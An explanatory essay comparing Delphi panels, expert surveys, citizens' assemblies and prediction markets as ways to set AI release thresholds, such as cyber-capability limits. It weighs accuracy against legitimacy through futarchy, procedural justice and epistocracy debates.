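# Accuracy and perceived legitimacy in gathering expert and public views for AI policy

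## Four ways of gathering views and how each is judged

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have to act on questions they cannot settle by measurement in advance, such as how likely a new model is to help criminals break into a hospital's network, or how much of that risk the public should bear. They can collect many people's judgements and use an aggregation method to combine them into one output, such as an estimate, a ranking or a set of recommendations. Four aggregation methods figure in debates about AI policy. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In an expert survey, specialists answer separately, usually once. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public drawn by lot deliberate and make recommendations. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen.

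These methods can be judged by two standards, accuracy and perceived legitimacy. Accuracy is how close a method's output comes to what turns out to be true. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision, or the way officials made it, as rightful and worth accepting, even when they dislike the result. The public may distrust the method with the best claim to accuracy, or readily accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

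### One question, four kinds of answer

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what level of measured capability should require them to restrict a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user gives it only a general goal. OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI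 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Other companies set different thresholds or none. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the published rules of three leading developers and found the thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified. They propose a shared minimum standard for cyber risk, based on a test in which a model must complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Extra safeguards would apply once a model's rate of full completion is distinguishable from zero. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview became the first models to complete all 32 steps, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

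Drawing any such line requires a factual judgement and a value judgement. For the factual part, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each success does. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then scale the result by how freely people can access the model. The value judgement is how much harm is too much. For this they borrow a benchmark of 1 billion dollars from laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than 1 billion dollars in damage.

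A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses similar numbers. It would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Safety advocates protested that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

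Suppose a government wanted outside advice and based its question on the simulated network attack. The answers below are invented, but each takes the form its method would produce.

| Method | The question as participants would get it | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | At what completion rate should a developer have to restrict release? | "20 per cent", the median after two rounds, with the panel's written reasons for going higher or lower |
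| Expert survey | The same | A distribution: 35 per cent of respondents would restrict after any success at all, 40 per cent at some rate between 10 and 50 per cent, and 25 per cent only above that or never |
| Citizens' assembly | When and how should the government restrict release? | Recommendations: hold back any model that completes the attack until an outside body has tested its safeguards, and give hospitals early access for defence |
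| Prediction market | Will an attack that uses a publicly released model do more than 1 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2027? | A price of 12 cents on a contract that pays one dollar |

The traders get a different question because nobody could settle a bet on where the line *should* be.

### Delphi panels

The Delphi method gathers expert views through repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models for risk estimation, traces these principles to work that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963. An organiser first picks the experts. Between 5 and 20 are enough, according to *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007). Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, so that nobody has to defer to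 an eminent colleague or defend a first guess. The experts answer again, and after the last round the organiser combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

The choice of the median matters in a small group. If nine experts propose completion rates of 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 per cent, the median is 20 and the mean is about 31. One expert's answer of 90 accounts for much of the difference. If that expert has a good argument, it should affect the result through the second round, when the others read it and revise their answers.

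One panel has already worked on something close to the opening question. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how various risk factors in an attack would change as AI models passed increasingly hard tests. The experts were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could readily reach. The researchers used a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the protocol. Experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates together and revise them, and the organisers then aggregate the revised estimates. Experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, which is meant to curb overconfidence. A single model of a ransomware attack on a smaller business had ten risk factors and five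 levels of capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, and the process took weeks or months.

Delphi panellists may receive a fee for their time, but they ordinarily gain nothing by being right. Agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are right. Green and colleagues, who favour the method, warn that with a misinformed group Delphi will "add only confidence to their ignorance".

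### Expert surveys

A survey can include more people, but they don't exchange reasons. The organiser defines a population, for instance everyone who published at certain machine-learning conferences in the past two years, and sends all of them the same questions. Respondents answer separately, usually once, without seeing each other's views. Most have no stake in the accuracy of their answers. Because replying is partly a choice, people with strong opinions about AI risk may be over-represented. The organiser can only partly correct for this by comparing respondents with non-respondents.

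The organiser then pools the answers. If each respondent gives a probability, the usual summary is the mean or the median. If each assigns weights to a range of possibilities, the organiser can average the weights to get a single pooled distribution. This distribution is useful because a summary figure may match no respondent's view. If half the respondents put the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack at 5 per cent and the other half at 45 per cent, the mean is 25 per cent, which none of them believes. A Delphi organiser who saw this split would circulate both groups' arguments and ask again, whereas a survey organiser can only report it.

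### Citizens' assemblies

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines a citizens' assembly as a randomly sampled group, meant to mirror the make-up of the population, that explores an issue and recommends policy. Organisers commonly invite thousands of random households, then hold a second draw among the volunteers so that the final group matches the census on features such as age, sex, region and education. Members are usually paid for their time. Over several days or weekends they hear and question speakers and talk in small groups, each with a facilitator. They then draft recommendations and vote on them.

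Members therefore see and hear far more of one another than Delphi panellists do, including faces, accents and who speaks with confidence. They are motivated by the fee, a sense of duty and the hope of influence, none of which depends on whether events prove them right.

Organisers have considerable power over the results. They choose the speakers and the framing, and often write the report. For example, the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public for the one-day Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange. This was a stakeholder assembly, with membership based around interested sectors, although one of its main proposals was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The University of Edinburgh (2026) presents the recommendations as its own, "shaped by" the discussions, and says they are not a verbatim record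 of what participants produced.

### Prediction markets

Anyone who can open an account and put up money may trade in a prediction market, so participants select themselves. They see the current price and don't have to explain their trades to one another. They trade for profit, buying when they think an event is more likely than the price implies and selling when they think it is less likely. The operator must define the event exactly before trading starts, because someone eventually has to pay the winners. The output is the latest price or an average of recent ones. Green and colleagues give the standard interpretation, in which a last trade at 22 cents means a probability of 0.22 if the contract pays one dollar when the event occurs and nothing otherwise.

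Why a price should equal a probability is less obvious than it looks. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supply a proof for traders who hold different beliefs and are moderately cautious with money (technically, traders with logarithmic utility). At a price p, a trader with wealth w who puts the probability at q will want to buy

w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

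contracts, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases have to equal sales, so these amounts must add up to zero across the market. If wealth has nothing to do with belief, that happens only when p is the average of all the q's. Take two traders with 100 dollars each, one who believes 0.95 and one who believes 0.65. At 80 cents the optimist wants to buy about 94 contracts and the other wants to sell about 94, so the market clears at their average belief. Where richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the richer count for more. Under other attitudes to risk the price drifts from the average, usually not by much, and the gap tends to widen near zero and one dollar and where opinions are widely spread.

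A market price differs from the share of people who expect the event, though people often read 80 cents as "80 per cent of people think it will happen". In the example just given, everyone in the market thinks the event more likely than not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, while polls suggested that 62 per cent of people thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. If many people are each only slightly confident, the price will be only slightly above 50 cents.

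In one special case, the price does depend on a headcount. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who are indifferent to risk and therefore stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At 80 cents, a buyer gets 1.25 contracts for each dollar, while a seller, who risks only 20 cents on each contract, can sell five. If all traders have equal wealth, four buyers balance one seller, so the price settles at 80 cents when 80 per cent of traders put the probability above 0.80. Those traders' beliefs might be 0.81 or 0.99. Manski concluded that an observer cannot infer from such a price how widely beliefs are spread, and can infer only roughly where their centre lies. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case. Their reading, that the price is close to the average belief of those who trade, is more plausible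 for a typical market, though that average can still be wrong.

### Scoring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

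Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports it expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 1.0 or 0.6 instead raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse. One result says little about a forecaster's accuracy, since an event with a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen one time in five. A fair comparison of methods needs many questions with known answers, and every method must face the same ones. Experimenters such as Graefe, in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, therefore use factual questions that they can mark at once. For quantities such as yearly losses from cybercrime, analysts measure accuracy by the distance between the estimate and the eventual figure.

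Once 2027 is over, the market's 12 cents in the table will score about 0.01 or about 0.77, depending on whether the event happens. The Delphi panel's "20 per cent" can never be scored, because it is a threshold for action and no later event could reveal the correct threshold. Two officials may agree on every probability and still disagree about the threshold, because one will accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster for the sake of better defensive tools and the other will not. Similarly, no event will show whether the California and New York laws were right to use a figure of 50 people rather than 30.

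Recommendations contain forecasts. An assembly that wants a model held back presumably expects harm if the developer releases it, and an analyst could express that expectation as a probability. But the forecast often couldn't be checked, because if the government follows the advice, nobody observes what an unrestricted release would have done.

### Satisfaction, trust, accountability and the right to decide

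When a method can't be judged on accuracy, or can be only in part, people tend to defend it as legitimate, which can mean several different things. One is that participants were satisfied with the process, usually measured by a questionnaire at the end. An assembly's hundred members may rate it highly even if the rest of the country has never heard of it.

Public trust is whether people who did not take part would rely on the process and on those who run it. Surveys can measure this, or something close to it. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey cited by the University of Edinburgh, 60 per cent of UK adults said they lacked a meaningful say in government decisions about AI. Distrust can end a method before anyone can judge its results. DARPA, the US military's research agency, once set up a market on events such as Middle Eastern regime changes and terrorist attacks. Green and colleagues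 mention it as a case where profiting from a bet may be morally objectionable, and note that the project ended one day after it was announced.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain the advice or decision and can face consequences for it. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, follow a common definition in which an actor provides information, others discuss it, and misconduct can bring sanctions. The present rules on releasing AI models provide weak accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI because only an internal group approves the risk models behind its thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. The law therefore does not penalise a developer for setting the wrong thresholds in that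 framework.

Normative legitimacy is whether a decision procedure has the right to be obeyed, whatever people think of it. Surveys cannot measure it, and claims about it rest on arguments about consent, equality or competence. A publicity campaign might persuade most citizens that a panel of industry insiders speaks for them, which would raise the panel's perceived legitimacy without changing its right to decide. Conversely, most people may resent a judgement that a court had every right to issue.

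Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, which also help to sort such arguments. Input legitimacy concerns citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. Output legitimacy concerns how good the results are. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which concerns how the process runs in between. Schmidt and Wood judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. An argument that a market is accurate appeals to output legitimacy, while one that an assembly resembles the population appeals to input legitimacy. A Delphi panel's written reasons count towards throughput legitimacy if the organiser publishes them.

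Scholars often assume that input and output can compensate for each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, or popular approval excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood deny that throughput can compensate in this way. On their view, a government that ran a Delphi panel with perfect transparency would still need public participation or good results to justify its release threshold. An undisclosed conflict of interest among the panellists, however, could discredit the threshold even if the government had both.

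## The case for choosing the most accurate method

One way to choose among the four methods is to use the one that has been right most often. Robin Hanson and Philip Tetlock have done much to develop this position. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wants betting markets to decide which policies become law. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on the same events and the organisers score them afterwards. Both want governments to listen to whoever has predicted well, regardless of rank or popularity.

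### The argument from track record

The argument has four steps:

1. Every policy rests on predictions about what it will do.
2. When those predictions are wrong, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the method that produced them.
3. Some methods have predicted better than others on questions that events have since answered.
4. A government should therefore use the method with the best record, even if people like another one more.

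In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues describe high-stakes policy debates as clashes between predictions, such as whether a central bank is about to push interest rates too high or too low. They find that these predictions often rest on elaborate theories of human nature, which people rarely question after apparent failures. A dispute over licensing AI models is similar. Supporters predict fewer attacks on hospitals, opponents predict slower work on the tools that defend them, and few people will check five years later who was right. A legislator who votes for a licence without naming a probability is still relying on a guess about whether it will work, even if they doubt that a one-off event can have a probability, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge many people do.

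The moral case for accuracy rests on the harm that mistakes do to outsiders. If regulators underestimate a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's network, patients suffer even if the advisory panel thought its process was fair. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, applies similar reasoning to whole nations. He argues that democracies often adopt policies that hurt most voters, even though someone knew or could have known that the policies were bad. He attributes an important part of the gap between rich and poor countries to such failures.

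Hanson cites the record of speculative markets as evidence that methods differ in accuracy. Betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six cases out of eight. Racetrack odds were more accurate than racetrack experts' predictions. He argues that markets do better because they give more influence to people who know more. In one set of election markets, the traders who posted offers for others to accept invested twice as much as the rest and made one-sixth as many errors.

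Prediction markets have mostly been tested on short-run questions with plenty of data, and mostly against polls and in-house forecasts. Hanson conceded that no study had compared markets directly with academic-style institutions, the closest thing on his list to a Delphi panel. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars nevertheless once argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, which itself describes today's markets as casinos.

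Tetlock's argument from track record doesn't depend on prediction markets being the most accurate method. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others and that people improve with practice. In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities directly and the organisers combine them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017) describes work by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which such polls could beat a market. Anyone who chooses methods by their track record should switch to polls wherever that result holds. Dan Gardner and Tetlock took this attitude in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), treating their disagreements with Hanson and other critics as hypotheses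 for which both sides could agree on a fair test.

### Futarchy

Hanson has turned the argument into a design for a whole government, which he named futarchy and sums up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens would elect representatives, whose main job would be to define a numerical measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. Under the basic rule, a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

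In *Futarchy*, Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institution for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well. He argues against putting experts in charge because they might use their power to benefit themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He thinks giving them an official advisory role would cause similar problems. In a betting market, by contrast, people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop trading.

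Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would require a licence to release the most capable AI models. It has already agreed on a welfare index from 0 to 100, which combines income, lifespan and employment and subtracts points for deaths and losses from AI-assisted attacks. An independent office will publish the index five years after the decision. An exchange opens two markets in contracts that pay one cent per index point. The prices in this example are invented.

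| | "Law" market | "No law" market |
|---|---|---|
| Price just before the decision | 66 cents | 61 cents |
| If the law passes | Trades stand, and each contract pays out after five years | The exchange cancels every trade and returns the money |
| If the law fails | The exchange cancels every trade and returns the money | Trades stand, and each contract pays out after five years |

Speculators expect the index to be five points higher with the law than without it. A small gap might be noise, so Hanson's rule requires a clear one. As an example of a strict test, he suggests a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. With one-cent spreads, a five-cent gap easily meets this test, and the law passes unless another market vetoes it. Traders in that market bet on welfare as parliament will define it a year later, so anyone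 who spots a mistake in the present index can bet that parliament will correct it.

The refund is what makes each price conditional. A trader who buys 100 contracts in the "law" market pays 66 dollars. If the law passes and the index reaches 70, she receives 70 dollars, and if it reaches only 60 she receives 60. If the law fails, she gets her 66 dollars back. Ignoring interest, her expected profit on each contract is

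P(law passes) × (the index she expects if it passes − 66).

The chance that the law passes affects the size of a trader's expected profit but not whether it is positive. If she expects 70 under the law, she should buy at 66, whether she thinks parliament is 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely to pass it.

Ordinary prediction markets give this kind of information only by luck. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a day when a scandal raised by 87 percentage points the probability that Graham Platner would leave Maine's Democratic primary. The Democrats' chance of winning the election rose by 9 points that day. Dividing 9 by 0.87 suggests that Platner's candidacy was reducing the party's chance of winning by about 10 points, provided the scandal affected that chance only through his candidacy. A pair of conditional markets would have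 given an estimate before the scandal, when the party could have made more use of it.

### What a conditional price leaves out

The 66 cents in the example is an estimate of welfare in the cases where the law passes, but Parliament needs to know how much welfare the law would *cause*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares the problem to a medical statistic. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, so a bettor should expect them to live longer even if the vitamin does nothing.

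Licensing could produce the same error. Suppose advanced AI is either benign or dangerous, with equal probability. Without the law, the index would be 70 if AI is benign and 50 if it is dangerous, and the law would add four points in either case. Ministers have secret evidence and treat the market prices only as advice. They pass the law 80 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is benign. Traders know all this but have not seen the evidence, so they would treat passage as a sign of danger. The "law" contract is therefore worth 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 74 = 58 cents, while the "no law" contract is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 cents. Judging by these prices, the law would lower the index by eight points, although it would actually raise it by four.

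Hanson has long known of this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says it arises only when the decision rests on information that the prices do not contain. He proposes letting the market make the decision directly, or letting people with inside knowledge trade so that prices reflect what they know before the decision. He would also announce a short period for the decision, so that traders need not worry about information that emerges later. He thinks large distortions would be rare.

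Dynomight argues that handing the decision to the market is not enough, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price when trading ends is flipped, and its contracts pay a dollar if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded. A trader should prefer the contract on B, even though B is less likely to land heads. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped, and she will get her money back. If they discover that B always lands heads, B will be flipped and her contract will pay a dollar.

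In 2025 a user of Manifold, a play-money betting site, set up such a market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the site's newsletter, reports that traders soon bid coin B up to 90 per cent. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that such prices are badly biased and traced the bias to new information coming out after traders set a price but before someone decides. In the Manifold test the operator revealed the nature of coin B a day before trading ended, so the final prices were sound. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision, because the markets might close without warning before the information comes out. In response, Hanson proposed holding a separate market before each possible moment of decision, with waiting as a third option.

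For an AI law, this would take careful scheduling. If a laboratory is due to publish safety tests of a new model next week, a vote this week has to include the option of waiting for them. A harder problem is that traders learn from one another. Dynomight argues that the closing price contains information that no single trader had when bidding, so each still has some reason to bid something other than an honest estimate. A commenter on the essay replied that the refund protects a trader only while the option looks unlikely to win, because someone whose own purchase would push a bad policy through can't count on getting the money back. If so, conditional markets may misprice the unlikely options and still rank the best one first. Neither side has proved its case for a realistic market.

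Traders may also have reason to bring about the worse decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can gain by getting a worse option chosen. In the licensing example, suppose a trader knows that welfare without the law would be 50, but the "no law" contract sells for 61 cents. She can make 11 cents on each contract she sells, but only if the law fails. This gives her a motive to push down the price in the "law" market, and if the law does fail, the exchange will cancel the trades she used to do it.

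According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best price does not always reward truthful forecasts, but choosing partly at random can, at least for a trader who thinks only about the current trade. For example, the government might choose the option with the higher price 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time. If trades in the rarer case paid 19 times as much, a trader would have the same expected gain from correcting either price. However, the government would sometimes impose a law it expected to do harm. Hanson proposes the milder step of randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that the market has approved, though he admits that this gives good estimates only for the case without the policy.

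Conditional markets have had few direct tests. In another Manifold experiment, the site used them to choose its moves in rock, paper, scissors against a single opponent. It won 4–3, a margin that luck could easily produce. Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments. Dynomight also wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence like any other observational statistic. On present evidence, that is safer than using prices to decide which laws to adopt.

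### Results first, acceptance later

People who favour accuracy expect good results to overcome any reluctance among citizens to accept government by speculators. Hanson would begin with companies, move on to an agency such as a central bank, and change a national constitution only after success at each earlier stage. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, describe his plan for markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He estimated that starting them would cost about 1 million dollars. Because the decisions would be public and the consequences quick, the markets would probably provide compelling evidence for the general idea.

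Hanson's argument has some historical support. A thirteenth-century papal decree prohibited marine insurance as usury, and a 1570 code in the Low Countries outlawed life insurance as gambling. Britain in effect banned the formation of joint-stock companies in 1720. All three are now ordinary business, and Hanson's explanation is that lawmakers granted exceptions once they recognised a higher purpose. Scoring forecasts may also moderate forecasters' political views. An article in Good Authority reports that tournament participants with strong views became more moderate when they were judged only on accuracy. The article recommends testing influential newspaper columnists in the same way.

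But Hanson's own account of voters counts against the claim. He cites American surveys from the 1990s in which 52 per cent of respondents saw some scientific truth in astrology and 47 per cent believed that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. Hanson argues that the public holds such views even though it largely knows that experts disagree. If expert opinion does not persuade these people, a market's record may not either. He suggests that voters need never confront what speculators believe, because a price can determine policy without anyone explaining the reasoning behind it. That might avoid a quarrel, but people who lose from a law would get no reasons for it.

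A method also can't produce results unless somebody permits a trial. The Pentagon market on Middle Eastern events, which Hanson helped to design, ended before it had any record. In *My Best Idea* (2026), written thirty years after he first posted the idea, Hanson says that organisations willing to test it have been hard to find because their decision-making is usually political, though a few trials have begun in recent years. According to Marginal Revolution, the world is still decades away from decision markets. Good results may produce acceptance in companies, where an owner can order a trial and watch the share price, but a government needs some acceptance before it can produce any results.

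### Questions the method can answer

Even with public consent, a market needs a question that resolves soon enough for traders to care. Someone who expects an index of 70 and buys at 66 cents would expect to gain 6 per cent over five years, while a savings account paying 4 per cent a year would earn nearly 22 per cent. The market could therefore stay wrong by several points, because nobody would find it worth correcting. Hanson's design avoids much of this problem by having people bet with shares in an index fund or inflation-indexed bonds, which keep earning a return while the bet is open.

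The effect also has to be large enough to show in the price. A real licensing law might change national welfare by only a tiny fraction of a point, too little to distinguish from noise. For small decisions, Hanson would use markets based on narrower measures, and here parliament could use yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks. But that measure leaves out the law's harms, including the loss of any defensive tools that developers abandon, so a market based on it alone might favor almost any restriction.

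A wider index could also mislead. Speculators earn money by predicting the published number, so they will favour a policy that raises the number even if it improves no one's life. If the index counts only the attacks that companies report, and licensed companies hide attacks for fear of losing their licences, the licensing law will look like a success. To reduce this danger, Hanson would forbid markets to approve policies that substantially change how officials measure welfare, and would use the median of several agencies' measurements of the same thing. He would also include everything that matters in the index, even if the data are rough. For licensing, parliament would have to decide in advance how many points to subtract for a death or a loss of privacy.

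Some people want AI laws mainly to prevent human extinction, but a bet on extinction can never pay out. Market prices therefore reflect only the futures in which someone survives to collect. Hanson proposes adding to the index an official estimate, made afterwards, of how close the nation came to destruction. No later event could confirm that estimate. Traders could predict it perfectly and still be wrong about the danger, because they would be forecasting the experts' judgment.

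## The case for choosing the method people accept

A government could also choose the method whose results people are most willing to accept. The practical argument is that officials may not adopt advice that people reject, and citizens may not obey it, so a rough estimate that people act on can do more good than a precise one they ignore. The moral argument is that knowing the right answer does not give anyone the right to impose it. Some political theorists add that this choice sacrifices little accuracy, because a large and varied group of ordinary people who talk an issue through tends to reach the right answer.

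### Fair treatment and obedience

The practical argument draws most on the work of Tom Tyler, a psychologist who has spent decades studying why people obey the law. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) argue that punishment works only while someone is watching and that threats can weaken people's own reasons for behaving well. On their account, people judge an authority fair if it hears them before deciding, applies its rules neutrally, treats them with respect and seems to mean well. They then feel they ought to obey, so they comply without surveillance, even when a decision goes against them.

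For Tyler's best-known study, researchers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's view of an authority's legitimacy depended more on whether they thought it had acted fairly than on whether they got what they wanted. In other research that Tyler and Mentovich describe, about 30 per cent of people who called the police for help said the problem remained unsolved, yet callers judged the police mainly by how they had handled the request. People may even accept worse results for more control. In a study by Mentovich, Tyler and a colleague, people asked to compare health plans preferred plans with a wide choice of doctors, even if those plans cost more or came with a shorter average life expectancy.

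Much of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Chicago researchers had to rely on what people said about their own lawbreaking, and in the first round all 1,575 respondents said they had never shoplifted. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because someone who already respects the police may for that reason both remember a traffic stop as fair and obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer studies and kept their earlier view that nobody had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy go together, but finds little evidence that efforts to police more fairly will substantially improve cooperation.

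Extending the argument from policing to AI policy is harder still. Drivers meet the officer who stops them, but hardly anyone will meet the officials who set a rule on releasing AI models. In survey experiments on policy decisions, people's acceptance depends more on whether they like the result than on how officials reached it. Fairness also seems to matter less when it comes from outsiders. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which a researcher treated Berkeley students disrespectfully, and the students' self-esteem fell if the researcher wore a Berkeley sweater but not a Stanford one. Many citizens might see a Delphi panel of AI engineers as outsiders, however carefully it consulted them.

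A release rule also needs obedience from only a few companies, which have lawyers and can expect inspections. The public's main power over such a rule is political, since voters and legislators can block it or have it repealed. The practical argument is stronger for rules that need millions of people to cooperate, such as a duty to label AI-generated images. COVID-19 lockdowns needed the public to stay at home, even though *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) cites them as a case where epidemiologists' expertise had to take precedence over public opinion. In an Australian study that Tyler and Mentovich cite, a sense of duty to the authorities explained compliance with the restrictions better than self-interest or concern about health did.

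An authority can also win obedience it does not deserve, and *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics that gain compliance need moral scrutiny as well as testing.

### "What makes you boss?"

The moral argument comes from David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University. The political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives his breakdown of the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that authority follows from them. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), where he opposes giving economists extra votes.

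Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Some mistaken views qualify, though crazy or vicious ones do not. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, atheists could reasonably object to laws justified by Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a citizen might reasonably doubt that the people who build AI systems are the best judges of how much risk everyone else should bear, even if they are.

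Accuracy still matters. Estlund argues that if fairness were enough, a government could settle everything by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally because nobody can influence the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner whom he privately believes innocent, because trials have some tendency to reach the truth and people with very different outlooks can recognise this. He would have no such duty if the verdict were random. Estlund would therefore choose the most accurate procedure among those that no qualified view can reject. Democracy qualifies if it is more accurate than chance, even if a panel of experts would be more accurate still.

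Estlund leaves open exactly which views qualify, and a lot depends on that. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he openly assumes, without argument, that people may reasonably dispute others' claims to political wisdom. A critic could say that anyone who rejects a well-tested method is being unreasonable. Estlund's best response to this is in his reply to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people more votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern well, but notes that the educated may also share biases of class or race that cancel the benefit. AI researchers might likewise share a financial interest in their field or an unusual enthusiasm for it. A citizen can reasonably object to being ruled by their advice without proving that this has distorted it.

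The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise is not enough to justify power, but thinks there is a better argument for epistocracy. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, because excluding them would at least be less unjust than universal suffrage. He need not claim that anyone deserves extra power, only that incompetent people should not have power over others. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* similarly argues that Estlund's objection to giving experts more power does not apply to taking power from the ignorant. Organisers could apply the idea to a citizens' assembly by dismissing members who fail a quiz after the briefings. However, someone would have to write the quiz, and those who fail may differ in background as well as knowledge.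 Estlund raises the same worry about the literacy tests that southern American states once used to decide who could vote.

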